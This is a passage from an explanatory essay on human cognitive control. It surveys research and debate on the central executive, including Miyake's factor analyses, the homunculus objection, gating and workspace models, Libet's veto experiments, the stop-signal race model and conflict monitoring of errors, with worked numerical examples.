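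The evidence for separating updating from inhibition is weaker. Merging them raised the misfit by 4.00, just above the 3.84 needed for statistical significance, and the confidence interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96. In an exploratory analysis without the assumed groupings, the tone test grouped more with the inhibition tests than with the other updating tests. The pattern may also change with age. Karr and colleagues (2018), in a review also called *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, re-examined 46 samples of 9,756 people in total. They found that researchers most often accepted models with one or two factors for preschool children, and other models at other ages.

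### One controller or several?

These results count against an executive with a single overall strength that determines how well people switch, update and inhibit. They do not rule out a single executive, because factor analysis analyzes differences between people, and one person's executive could be better at switching than at updating.

Even a single factor would not have proved that there is one controller. People who run fast also tend to jump far, but nobody infers that a single organ produces both abilities. Miyake and colleagues suggest that the three abilities may overlap because all nine tests require people to keep a goal in mind, or because they all involve suppressing something. Many separate processes could share either requirement. A controller that worked equally well in everyone would not show up in the analysis, because it would cause no differences between people.

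None of the three abilities predicted how well students could complete mazes while also generating words, even though coordinating two tasks is one of the executive's standard functions. This result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that the three abilities make up the whole executive. Miyake and colleagues warn against reading much into a null result, but suggest that coordination may be a further ability.

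Cooper (2010), in *Cognitive Control*, objects that the analysis doesn't explain how people perform the tasks. In a widely accepted model of the Stroop task, a well-practised pathway for reading words competes with a weaker one for naming colours. To name the colour, a person needs enough extra input to the colour pathway for it to outweigh reading, but nothing has to suppress the word. If this model is right, the tests of "inhibition" may partly measure how well people strengthen the weaker response, a possibility that Miyake and colleagues also allow.

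The same kind of input can explain why switching takes time. Gilbert and Shallice simulated people alternating between reading words and naming colours, and assumed that some activation from the last task persisted into the next. After a switch, this leftover activation makes responses to the new task slower and less accurate. Cooper notes that a single mechanism, biasing attention, explains both effects, although the correlations suggest that switching and inhibition are distinct. The factors may therefore not correspond to separate parts of the mind.

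In later work on inhibition, Friedman and Miyake found that the abilities to suppress habitual responses and to ignore distractions were closely related, but that neither was related to the ability to resist information that used to be relevant (as described in Buehler 2018, *The Central Executive System*). This difference could matter for a person with a learned error. A woman who is good at not blurting things out may be no better than anyone else at keeping last year's timetable from intruding when she tries to recall this year's.

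### The search for a place in the brain

Some critics deny that the executive exists, on the ground that nobody can find it in the brain. Buehler sets out their argument in roughly this form:

1. Evidence from the brain shows that the executive is not any narrowly defined region or fully specified mechanism.
2. A coherent account of the executive has to identify it with such a region or mechanism.
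3. So the executive does not exist.

The psychologist Alan Allport argued for the first premise in 1993. Deliberately directing attention activates the parietal cortex, the frontal eye fields and structures deep in the brain, while preparing for a task involves several parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front. He concluded that a "general-purpose, functionally undifferentiated central executive" was highly implausible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that any single part of the brain is in overall charge. He accepted that the frontal lobes help people plan and order their behaviour, but called looking for a boss there "a wild goose chase".

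In reply to the first premise, Buehler argues that the prefrontal cortex may exercise control by changing the activity of other regions, so we should expect activity in many places. When people looked at a display to remember it, activity was higher in the prefrontal cortex and in the regions that process such displays than when they just looked. This is only a correlation, but experimenters have also interfered with the prefrontal cortex directly. Cooling it in cats strengthened responses to sensory stimulation, which suggests that the prefrontal cortex normally dampens them. In monkeys, cooling it reduced activity in a visual region further back in the brain, and the animals became worse at recalling items from working memory.

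The philosopher Catherine Stinson objected in 2009 that a controller would need wide connections, but that having them does not make a region a controller. Finding a region with the right connections would help only if there were already a reason to think that the brain contained a controller. Buehler answers that the behavioural studies provide such a reason, and that the prefrontal cortex is a plausible place for the functions they identify.

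Against the second premise, Buehler points out that psychologists often explain behaviour successfully without knowing the mechanism in the brain. Much of what they know about how people recognise objects comes from behavioural experiments and computer models, and they can accept that people have this ability without a complete account of the neurons. Baddeley likewise intended his model to be useful whether or not it mapped neatly onto anatomy.

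This is Buehler's stronger reply, because it would hold even if the account of the prefrontal cortex were wrong. In replying to the first premise, Buehler concedes more to the critics than may be apparent. Allport attacked the idea of a general-purpose executive with no internal divisions, whereas Buehler defends a set of functions spread over interacting networks. These functions also don't match the frontal lobes perfectly, since Miyake and colleagues cite patients with frontal damage who do well on executive tests and patients with damage elsewhere who do very badly.

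Buehler's brain studies are from 2015 or earlier. Bechtel and Huang (2022), in *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, cite later work in which the frontal cortex seems to apply rules in layers, so that one piece of context controls how another is used. For example, a child may learn to speak softly indoors, and then learn that this applies only when an adult is nearby. But Bechtel and Huang also report control signals that travel sideways and from lower levels to higher ones. So the prefrontal cortex influences much of the brain, but other regions also influence it. The cooling experiments cannot show that it has final control.

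### The homunculus objection

A different criticism would apply even if scientists found the executive's exact location. Suppose someone asks how a person manages to concentrate on a sum, and the answer is that her central executive knows what is important and ignores the rest. This only moves the question inside her head, to a *homunculus*, or little person, who can do what she can do. The argument is:

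1. The executive is supposed to explain how people direct their thoughts and solve problems.
2. To do its job, the executive must itself be able to direct thoughts and solve problems.
3. Nobody explains an ability by assigning the same ability to an inner part, because the inner part then needs an explanation too.
4. So the executive does not explain how people direct their thoughts and solve problems.

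Allport complained that the executive had "practically unconstrained explanatory powers" and so produced no testable hypotheses. Dennett allowed psychologists to posit inner parts, provided they broke the executive down into simpler components that work unconsciously and without supervision.

Baddeley accepted much of this. In *Exploring the Central Executive*, he acknowledged that critics could call the executive little more than a homunculus, and proposed to analyse its functions separately. As Baddeley, Allen and Hitch describe the plan, psychologists would list the capacities the homunculus needed, such as focusing attention, dividing it, switching between tasks, and connecting working memory with long-term memory. They would then explain each one in turn, until there was nothing left for the homunculus to do.

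Buehler denies the second premise. When someone adds 123,145 and 224,187, her executive starts the process, keeps the numbers and the carried digits available, and suppresses memories of yesterday's lunch. The person, not the executive, does the adding, using her knowledge of arithmetic, much as a person eats lunch while her stomach digests it. The executive supplies some of what she needs to add, but it doesn't have her ability to add.

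A critic may object that switching, remembering and suppressing are also things that people do. Buehler replies that many of these operations happen without the person doing them, and that the explanation would be useful even if the person did do them. Suppose someone gets a sum wrong while trying to remember a list of letters with loud music playing. Remembering the letters uses up some of the resources she needs to ignore the music, so it distracts her. This explanation is more informative than saying that her ability to add failed on this occasion, and experimenters can test it by changing the number of letters.

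The reply answers the charge that the executive explains nothing, but it doesn't fully remove the homunculus. Something still has to determine that the carried digit is relevant to the sum and that thoughts of yesterday's lunch are not. If the executive suppresses those thoughts because it understands what the sum requires, it is doing some of the thinking it was supposed to explain. Buehler admits that research on the executive has not yet produced fully successful mathematical models, and a list of functions does not show how a mechanism without understanding could apply them at the right time.

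His defence also does not cover a central decider. Allocating memory and attention to a calculation is different from judging the result. When the girl checks her answer by adding back, the executive could help her switch to the new task and hold off writing until she has finished, but the addition, not the executive, would show that the answer is wrong.

### A gate that learns what to keep

Randall O'Reilly, Michael Frank and Thomas Hazy tried to remove the homunculus by having the control system learn what is relevant. In their computer model, the prefrontal cortex holds information by staying active, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, work as gates. A "Go" signal opens a gate so that new information replaces the old, while a "NoGo" signal keeps the gate shut so that the old information stays.

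In one of the tasks they used, digits and letters appear one at a time. If the most recent digit was 1, the target is an X that comes straight after an A. If it was 2, the target is a Y that comes straight after a B. The model has to keep the digit through a long series of letters, while replacing each letter as the next one arrives. It learns to do so in the following way:

1. At first, the gates open and close more or less at random.
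2. Sometimes the model happens to keep the digit, responds correctly, and receives a reward.
3. A signal modelled on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, registers that the result was better than expected.
4. This signal strengthens the connections that produced the successful gating, so the model is more likely to keep a digit next time.

No part of the model needs to understand the task. The model's connections come to reflect which information has been useful, and they are the kind of simple component Dennett asked for. Learning also involves credit assignment, because the decision to keep a digit may come several letters before the reward that shows it was right.

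The explanation does not fully account for people, who can do this task after hearing the instructions once, whereas the model needs a great deal of practice. It also implies that control can go wrong in the same way as anything else people learn. If a child had learned to discard the ten she carried as soon as she looked at the next column, the error would lie in how she controls her working memory. An executive of this kind could not inspect her learned errors from outside, because some of them would be part of it.

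### Control without a summit

Learned gating still gives the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia a special role, but Bechtel and Huang question whether the nervous system as a whole has a top-level controller. They contrast a pyramid, in which local controllers send information to higher ones and follow their commands, with a *heterarchy*, in which controllers influence one another within and across levels and none controls all the others.

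Bechtel and Huang give the example of the leech, which has clusters of neurons along its body that can each decide how to move. The clusters influence one another until the whole animal does the same thing. In people, separate parts of the hypothalamus regulate feeding, wakefulness and the daily body clock. The neocortex cannot reset the clock directly, but it can send the person outside into daylight. Bechtel and Huang compare the evolution of such systems to programmers patching old software. New connections survive when they help the organism in its present environment, so there is no reason to expect a tidy hierarchy.

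Without a central executive, the controllers need another way to avoid working against each other. They all receive feedback from the same world, and hormones carry information about the body to many of them at once. Neighbouring controllers also influence each other directly, as in the leech. The basal ganglia combine assessments from many parts of the brain in a competition between Go and NoGo signals, which Bechtel and Huang compare to a vote.

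Voting can produce better decisions than any one voter. If each of three independent controllers is right with probability *p*, the probability that most of them are right is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But this gain depends on the controllers making their errors independently. If all three have learned from the same misprinted timetable, they will be wrong together, and the vote will be no more reliable than one of them alone. Voting also lowers accuracy when each controller is usually wrong. With *p* at 0.4, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. A mind made of many controllers is therefore not necessarily better at correcting learned errors than one with a central decider.

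The basal ganglia are a central decider in a limited sense, since they receive candidate actions and, for many of them, determine which one wins. But they do this like a returning officer, who counts the votes and announces the winner without choosing it, and counting candidate actions isn't the same as judging beliefs. The leech shows that a nervous system can act coherently without a central controller, but not that human deliberation works the same way.

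Eisenreich and colleagues go further than Bechtel and Huang, arguing that there may be no separate controllers, because control can emerge from simple interactions between the processes it regulates. Bees choose a new nest site in a similar way. Scouts that have found a good site recruit others to it, and the swarm settles on one without any bee comparing them all. Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society is a related idea.

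### Broadcasting without a supervisor

A mind without a central executive still needs a way to share information among its parts. Dennett thought people could consider so many things so flexibly because specialised processes in the brain are accessible to one another, not because a higher executive consults them. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, describes how this access could work. It proposes that many specialised processes run at the same time, mostly unconsciously, and that their contents compete for entry to a workspace with very limited capacity. Whatever enters becomes available throughout the system, so other processes can use it, add to it, or produce something that displaces it.

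Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later proposed that neurons with long-distance connections, many of them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, do the broadcasting. On their account, a person becomes conscious of a stimulus when it wins the competition and sets off activity that spreads and sustains itself. The prefrontal cortex is important in this theory mainly because of its connections, and it doesn't have to contain a supervisor.

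Suppose the woman at the party glances at a timetable and the time 11:20 wins the competition. It can now reach the process that estimates how long the walk to the station takes, and the one about to accept another drink. It may also activate her old belief about 11:40, so that the two conflict. She can then correct the old belief, which she couldn't have done if the two had stayed in separate fragments. But false information can be broadcast as widely as true information. If 11:40 had won because she had heard it more often, the wrong time would have reached the same processes.

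A workspace could also coexist with an executive that influences which competing contents enter it, as Norman and Shallice's supervisory system influences which schema is selected. The disagreement is over whether this influence comes from a distinct system or from the other competing contents. Behavioural tests like Miyake's cannot settle this, because people could differ in how well they switch, update and inhibit under either arrangement.

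### Why it feels as if someone decides

Most people would say they know from experience that they have a central decider. When the woman puts down her glass and goes to find her coat, she feels that she decided to leave, not that one group of processes overrode another.

One explanation is that this inner agent is part of a model her brain has learned in order to predict itself. People learn early that they can often predict what something will end up doing without being able to predict how it will do it. A hungry cat may go around the chair or under it, but it will get to its bowl. The natural way to represent this is that the cat wants the food. The same pattern occurs within a person's own mind. When an attractive idea comes to her, she can't predict what ideas will follow about how to achieve it, but she often ends up doing it. She may therefore come to represent her own mind as containing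 something that wants and decides.

Such a model would also explain why she attributes only some of her behaviour to herself. She sees leaving the party as her own doing because it fits what she wants to want. If she stays for another drink despite her plans, she may say that an urge got the better of her, although her brain produced both actions. The feeling also doesn't reveal where the deciding happens. Most people today feel that they are somewhere behind their eyes, but the Roman poet Lucretius placed the ruling mind in the chest.

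Bechtel and Huang reach a similar view through a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A scientist called Jones explains other people's behaviour by supposing that they have inner states called thoughts. He then trains one of them, Dick, to report his own thoughts, rewarding him when his reports match what Jones has inferred from his behaviour. Dick becomes good at this without knowing how he does it. He has learned to describe himself usefully, but it doesn't follow that he is observing the inner workings of his mind.

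This explanation does not show that the feeling is wrong. A brain with a central decider might learn to represent it, and people would then feel much as they do now. A brain with many interacting controllers could learn the same simple model because that model predicts the person's behaviour well enough. The woman would report the same experience of deciding to leave in either case, so no one can tell from her report which kind of brain she has.

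## Can a decision be vetoed at the last moment?

In the early 1980s, the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet asked people performing very simple acts when they first felt they were deciding to act, and compared their answers with recordings of their brain activity. He concluded that the brain begins to prepare an act before the person is aware of wanting to do it, but that she can still consciously veto it in the last fraction of a second.

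### Libet's clock

In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke reported that a slow electrical change at the top of the head precedes voluntary movements, sometimes by more than a second. Researchers call it the *readiness potential*, and they have to average recordings of many movements to see it. In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet describes comparing its timing with that of the conscious wish to move. Nine people flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it, in series of 40, while watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each flick, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

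| Time before the muscle became active | Event |
|---|---|
| 1,050 ms | Readiness potential begins, if the person reported some planning |
| 550 ms | Readiness potential begins, if the act was spontaneous |
| 200 ms | Reported awareness of the wish to move |
| 150 ms | Awareness of the wish, after Libet's correction |
| 50 ms | Last moment at which, according to Libet, the person could stop |

Libet moved the reported time of the wish to act about 50 ms later because people reported feeling a weak pulse on the skin about 50 ms before it came, and he assumed they also placed their wish too early. On his figures, the brain starts preparing a spontaneous act about 400 ms before the person is aware of wanting to do it. Awareness comes 150 ms before the muscle becomes active, and the act can't be stopped in the last 50 ms, so the person has about 100 ms to stop it.

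Later experiments have generally confirmed this order of events, but the times vary widely. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) cites one experiment in which reported awareness came only 74 ms before the movement, which would leave 24 ms for a veto, and another in which it came about 355 ms before, which would leave about 300 ms. The wording of the instructions also matters, as the interval between the reported wish and the reported movement was 28 ms longer in experiments that asked about an "urge" than in those that asked about an "intention". Triggiani and colleagues conclude that the clock method is inaccurate, so nobody knows how long Libet's window is, or whether everyone has one.

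Most of Libet's participants described what they felt as "wanting" or an "urge". The philosopher Alfred Mele, one of Triggiani's co-authors, argues that wanting to do something leaves open whether one will do it, whereas intending to do it settles the matter. Someone may want to go to two parties on the same evening, but once she intends to go to one, she starts making travel plans. If Libet's participants stopped an urge before forming an intention, they had not yet made a decision that they could veto.

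### Libet's evidence for a veto

Libet had no doubt that people can veto an act. His participants sometimes reported feeling an urge to move and suppressing it, and most people have held back an urge to say something rude. However, Libet's computer saved a recording only when the wrist muscle became active, so he had no record of what happened in the brain before these spontaneous vetoes.

Libet asked people to prepare to move at a prearranged time and then to veto the movement 100 to 200 ms beforehand. A large readiness potential appeared, which he took as a sign that they had been preparing to move. But they knew from the start that they were not going to move, so their veto does not show that someone can reverse a decision she fully intended to carry out.

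### A duel with a computer

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tried to interrupt people who did intend to move. Ten people played a game that the same research group also describes in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*. Each player could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever she liked. She won a point if a light on the screen was green when she pressed, and lost a point if it had already turned red. The experiment went as follows:

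1. At first, the light turned red at random times while the researchers recorded the players' brain activity.
2. The researchers used these recordings to train a program to recognise the activity that comes before a press.
3. The program then analysed each player's brain activity as she played, and turned the light red when it predicted a press.

When the light changed at random, players pressed in time on about two-thirds of trials. Once the program was making predictions, they did so on only a third. On roughly 20% of these later trials they pressed after the light turned red, and on about 15% they started to move but stopped before completing the press.

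In the remaining trials, the light turned red and the player didn't move. She might have cancelled a movement, or the program might have made a false prediction. Two findings suggest that at least some of these players had cancelled a movement. In 40% of the later trials, the program recorded its prediction without changing the light. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 ms before the player moved, but when the light turned red that early, players rarely moved. Also, a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms, was present when the program had turned the light red and the player didn't move, but not when the light had turned red at random.

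The researchers concluded that people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun if the light turns red at least about 200 ms before they would have moved. After this *point of no return*, they can't avoid starting to move, though they may still stop partway. The point probably varies from one movement to the next, and other methods give different estimates. *Probing for Intentions* cites Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate of about 130 ms.

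### Who decided to stop?

The players stopped because a light signalled them to. Reimer (2022), in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, points out that this differs from the spontaneous veto that Libet's participants reported. Suppose the driver heading for the fish store starts to turn towards home, and his passenger shouts. If he brakes in time, that shows he can stop, but not that he would have noticed the wrong turning by himself.

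The light only gave the players information, and they still had to apply the rule that red means "don't press". But the game supplied both the rule and the moment to apply it, so it can't show how a person decides to stop when nothing prompts her. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, noted that the similarities and differences between prompted and unprompted stopping were poorly understood. To compare them, they gave the same people a task of each kind in a brain scanner.

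### A race between going and stopping

In 1984, Logan and Cowan proposed a race model of how people stop a response when they receive a signal. In the model, one signal starts a go process and another starts a stop process. The two run independently, and whichever finishes first determines whether the person responds, so no third process has to choose between them.

When someone stops successfully, there is no response to time, but the model lets us work out how long stopping takes. Suppose a woman has to press a key whenever a circle appears, and her median response time is 450 ms. On some trials, a tone sounds 250 ms after the circle to tell her to stop, and she succeeds half the time. According to the model, she fails when her go process finishes before her stop process. Half of her ordinary responses take less than 450 ms, and she fails half the time, so the stop process must finish about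 450 ms after the circle appears. It started at 250 ms, so stopping takes about 200 ms.

More generally, let *F*(*t*) be the proportion of her ordinary responses that take less than time *t*. If the tone comes after a delay *d* and stopping always takes a time *s*, she will press the key despite the tone with probability

*F*(*d* + *s*).

If the tone comes at 300 ms, the stop process finishes at 500 ms. If 70% of her ordinary responses take less than 500 ms, she will now fail to stop 70% of the time.

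This calculation assumes that the tone does not change the speed of the go process. If so, her failed stops should be faster than her usual responses, because only the fast responses happen before she can stop them. In the first example, they would all take less than 450 ms. But when the stop signal comes very soon after the go signal, failed stops can be slower than ordinary responses, as if the signal had slowed the go process without stopping it. People may also respond more slowly throughout a session because they are waiting for a possible stop signal, so the median from one part of the session may be wrong for another.

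The stop process also has to interact with the go process at some point in order to stop it. Reimer describes a later version of the model, by Logan and colleagues, in which the stop process overrides the growing go activity and keeps it from reaching the threshold for movement. The two processes are therefore at best approximately independent, and only until the stop process takes effect. The 200 ms in the example is only as reliable as that approximation.

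Under the race model, the point of no return may just reflect how long stopping takes. The 200 ms in the game started when the light turned red, so it included the time the player needed to see the light and react. If stopping takes 200 ms, a light that turns red 250 ms before a movement will stop it, but a light that turns red 150 ms before it will be too late. The brain might then remain uncommitted until just before the movement starts. Alternatively, stopping might take 150 ms, and the last 50 ms might be irreversible, as Libet thought. The game measures only the sum of the stopping time and any irreversible period. A veto that needed no external signal could perhaps come later than 200 ms before the movement, but the game did not test for one.

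### What starts a veto?

If unconscious brain activity starts the wish to move, it might also start the veto. Libet's earlier work made this hard to deny, because he had found that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce awareness. If someone consciously vetoed an act 100 ms before it was due, the brain activity behind her veto would have had to begin about 600 ms before the act, which is earlier than the readiness potential for the act.

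Libet replied that a veto is a control function, which differs from becoming aware of a wish, and that no experiment had ruled out a veto without unconscious preparation. The lack of evidence against this idea supports it only weakly, particularly as he gave no independent reason to think a veto is exempt from the half-second of activity.

The psychologist Max Velmans suggested that a veto could begin unconsciously and still be the person's own free choice. Libet rejected this, comparing such a choice to someone's actions during an epileptic seizure, for which nobody holds her responsible because she cannot consciously control them. Reimer traces the disagreement to Libet's view of the person as separate from her brain, like a driver who can only brake while the car steers itself. If the person is not separate from her brain, a veto that starts there can still be hers.

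Reimer finds a similar view in the work of Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, although they insist that the veto is a brain process. They compare the preparation of a movement to a row of falling dominoes, from which the person might remove one in time to stop the rest. Reimer accepts that stop signals in the brain override go signals, but thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the person herself acts against her brain signals.

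Schultze-Kraft and colleagues also cite an experiment by Brass and Haggard (2007) that, according to Reimer, identified a region of the cortex involved in the veto. Knowing the region helps show where a veto happens but not what causes it, since the region could be starting the veto or carrying out one that something else started.

Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for a cause of the choice in the brain activity that preceded it. In each trial, a coloured circle told participants to press a key immediately, to press it after the shortest possible delay, not to press it, or to choose between pressing immediately and delaying. Participants earned 3p for each fast response to the instruction to press immediately, which encouraged them to be ready on every trial. The researchers analysed activity recorded at the top of the head in 13 people during the 150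 ms before the circle appeared, when participants could not yet know which instruction was coming.

This preparatory activity was stronger before people freely chose to press immediately than before they chose to delay. There was no such difference when the circle told them what to do. Free choices also took about 90 ms longer than instructed responses, which suggests that people were still deciding after they saw the circle. Filevich and colleagues concluded that conscious decisions to hold back may depend on the state of the brain beforehand.

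The evidence is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. They divided the 150 ms into three equal periods and found a significant difference between free choices to press and to delay in only one, without correcting for multiple tests. Instead of asking people what they had chosen, they counted the faster half of each person's free responses as choices to press immediately and the slower half as choices to delay, so a lapse of attention could have counted as a decision to hold back. They replied that the two halves differed by about 600 ms, which is too much for lapses alone to explain. But people still pressed after delaying, and a brief delay may not work in the same way as cancelling a movement.

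Even if the difference is real, it is between averages, so it doesn't show that earlier activity determined any particular choice. Hunger makes a person more likely to accept a biscuit, but she doesn't accept it until someone offers it. The experiment makes it less plausible that a veto has no unconscious causes, but it doesn't show that the choice is made before the person is aware of making it.

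These results also don't show that a central decider starts the veto. A red light, a remembered rule or a competing habit could start a stop process, and in the race model the result depends only on which process finishes first. A central decider might start the stop process in some cases, but we would still need to explain why it did so then and not a moment later.

### Had the brain already decided?

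Libet gave consciousness a veto because he thought the readiness potential showed that the brain had already begun the act. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2012. In their model, activity in the brain's motor areas fluctuates, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. If the activity is *x*, then over a short time Δ*t* it changes by

(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise.

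Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, present because the person has agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, the activity would settle at *I*/*k*. To use invented numbers, if *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, it would settle at 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the person will move only when a random fluctuation raises the activity to that level.

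Averaging over many movements makes these fluctuations look like a steady build-up. Averaging a river's level over the days before each flood would also show a steady rise, but it would leave out any times the river rose almost as far and then fell without flooding. If Schurger is right, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, within about 150 ms of the movement, so the start of the readiness potential does not mark a decision.

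Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026), in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, compared brain activity before a movement with activity when no movement followed. Fifteen people watched a slideshow of nature photographs. In half the trials, they pressed a button when they wanted to see the next photograph. In the other half, it appeared automatically after a delay drawn from their own viewing times. On average, brain activity started to build up between half a second and just over a second before a press, depending on how the researchers measured it. But a program trained to distinguish the two kinds of trial did little better than chance until about 100 ms before the press.

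The researchers then compared activity just before a press with activity earlier in the same trial, as many previous studies had done. The program now seemed to detect an upcoming press much sooner, but its accuracy showed the same early rise on simulated data that contained no early signal. The apparent early prediction could therefore come from brain activity drifting over time.

These findings weaken the earlier evidence for a veto. The players who stopped early in the duel may have been inclined to press without having decided to, in which case they had no decision to reverse. The duel's program had learned by comparing activity before a press with activity before the trial, so it may sometimes have turned the light red when no press was coming. Libet's prearranged vetoes are also less convincing, because a slight build-up appeared even before the photographs changed automatically. Some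 of the readiness potential he recorded may have come from waiting for the agreed time.

The study is a preprint, and the researchers have not yet revised it in response to reviews. They acknowledge that activity in individual neurons might commit a person to a movement earlier, undetected by electrodes on the scalp. The program also predicted some participants' presses earlier than others'. Choosing when to move on from a photograph may differ from flicking a wrist for no reason, though the researchers found similar results with three people who did a task like Libet's.

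Another preprint, *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (2025), also separates the readiness potential from the decision. Two other brain signals rose more steeply before faster responses and reached about the same level each time, as expected if a decision builds up to a threshold. The readiness potential also reached a consistent level, but its steepness was less reliably related to response speed. It looked more like a late gate for moving the hand than the decision itself. This fits a late commitment, but fits less well with Schurger's view that the readiness potential reflects the accumulating activity.

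*Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action* (2025) uses a computer model to offer a possible explanation for why people might be unable to stop once they are committed to an action. In the model, repeating an action teaches the brain a circuit for it in which activity reinforces itself. When background activity reverberates strongly enough in this circuit, the whole circuit suddenly becomes active. This feedback could produce the point of no return without any process having made a final decision.

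### From movements to beliefs

These experiments studied simple movements with little at stake, so the results may not apply to more serious decisions. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites studies that seem to find no readiness potential before deliberate choices. The woman who leaves a party to catch her train has reasons to go at that moment, unlike someone flicking a wrist in a laboratory.

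These experiments apply even less to beliefs. Researchers can count back from the moment an electrode detects muscle activity, but a belief has no equivalent starting point, and on the Spinozan account beliefs are never prepared first and approved later. The 200 ms limit on stopping a foot is therefore not evidence of how late a person can reject an idea.

Vetoing a movement, like crossing out a wrong answer, also leaves its cause unchanged. Suppose the woman reaches for another drink at 11:10 because she thinks she has half an hour left, but draws back her hand when a friend calls her name. She may reach for it again when the friend has gone. If she has an independent 50% chance of stopping herself each time, the probability that she fails at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Getting better at stopping would lower that probability, but she would still keep reaching for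 the drink.

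## How a mind notices that it has made an error

People often notice a mistake before anyone tells them. Researchers usually study this with the flanker task, in which a person sees a row of letters such as SSHSS and has to press one button if the middle letter is H and another if it is S. When the outer letters, or flankers, conflict with the middle letter, they make the wrong response more likely. According to *Metacognition in human decision-making*, even modest time pressure can raise the error rate on these trials above 20%. But people frequently correct their errors straight away. When Gehring and Fencsik recorded muscle activity in both hands in 1999, the correct hand typically began to respond while the wrong one was still responding.

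Around 1990, two laboratories independently discovered an electrical sign of such errors, called the *error-related negativity*. It is a brief negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp that appears within about a tenth of a second of a wrong response and is followed by a slower positive wave. Researchers have mostly traced the negativity to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, but *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring* cites more recent work that places its source in nearby motor areas.

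The negativity appears without any feedback from the experimenter, so something in the brain must distinguish errors from correct responses. *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* summarises the mismatch theory, on which the brain compares the response a person made with the one she intended. But it is puzzling that she pressed the wrong button if her brain already had the right response available. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that the right response arrives late.

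### Conflict between responses

Botvinick and colleagues define *conflict* as the simultaneous activation of responses that a person can't make together. In their computer models, such responses inhibit each other. If two responses have activations *a*₁ and *a*₂, and *w* is the strength of the inhibition between them, the conflict is

*w* × *a*₁ × *a*₂.

With *w* at 1, activations of 0.5 and 0.5 give a conflict of 0.25, while activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. For the same total activation, conflict is greatest when the two responses are equally active. If only one response is active, conflict is zero, even if that response is wrong.

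In the model of the flanker task, an error typically unfolds as follows:

1. Random noise gives the wrong response a head start, and it crosses the threshold for action before the model has finished processing the letters.
2. Processing continues, and the correct response becomes more active.
3. For a short time both responses are active, so conflict rises sharply just after the error.

This sequence matches the timing of the error-related negativity. It also explains why Dehaene and colleagues found no negativity after errors when people had to wait two seconds before responding, since the competition would probably have ended by then. The signal therefore depends on more than whether the response was wrong. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* adds that a smaller negativity follows some correct responses, especially on high-conflict trials. It also cites results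 that are harder to reconcile with the theory.

### Raising control without an overseer

A mechanism can measure conflict without any information about which response is right. (Marvin Minsky's B-brain, a part of the mind that watches another part instead of the outside world, is a related idea.) In the models, conflict on one trial adjusts the strength of control on the next. If *C* is the current strength of control and *E* is the conflict, then

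new *C* = *λC* + (1 − *λ*)(*αE* + *β*).

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old level persists, and *α* and *β* convert conflict into a level of control.

In the flanker model, *C* is the attention given to the middle letter. Total attention is fixed at 3, and the two sides share the rest equally. Suppose *C* is 1.5, which leaves 0.75 for each side, and *λ* is 0.5. If the conflict on this trial makes *αE* + *β* equal to 2.5, the new *C* is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2. Each side now gets 0.5, so the flankers have less influence on the next response. After a few easy trials, attention spreads out again.

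With this loop, the model reproduced Gratton and colleagues' finding that conflicting flankers disturb people less if the previous trial also had them. In another model, conflict made the responses less ready to fire, which reproduced people's tendency to be slower and more accurate after an error. Neither model contains anything that understands the task. This answers part of the homunculus objection, because it shows how control could increase at the right moment without an inner person deciding that it should.

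But the modellers had already specified what control would do in each task, as instructions do for people. Conflict changed only how strongly control acted, which can't explain one result from the Stroop task. A colour word that usually appears in a mismatched ink interferes less with naming the ink than one that usually appears in its own colour, even if both are in the same list. People don't know which word will come next, so a general increase in control can't produce the difference. In *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) showed that the 2001 model failed to reproduce this difference, and built a version that adjusts control for each item separately.

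### Looking for the signal in the brain

Kerns, Cohen and colleagues, in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, also used the Stroop task, to test whether conflict in the brain leads to more control. Greater conflict-related activity in the anterior cingulate predicted greater prefrontal activity and larger adjustments in behaviour afterwards. The evidence for this link is weaker when people make errors. In *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts*, people in a scanner tried to withhold a response when they received a stop signal. When they succeeded, activity in the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, correlated with later prefrontal activity. When they failed, later prefrontal activity correlated with activity in the thalamus and insula, but not in the medial frontal cortex. This is a problem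 for the theory that errors increase control because they cause conflict. Many regions outside the medial frontal cortex also showed the correlation after successful stops.

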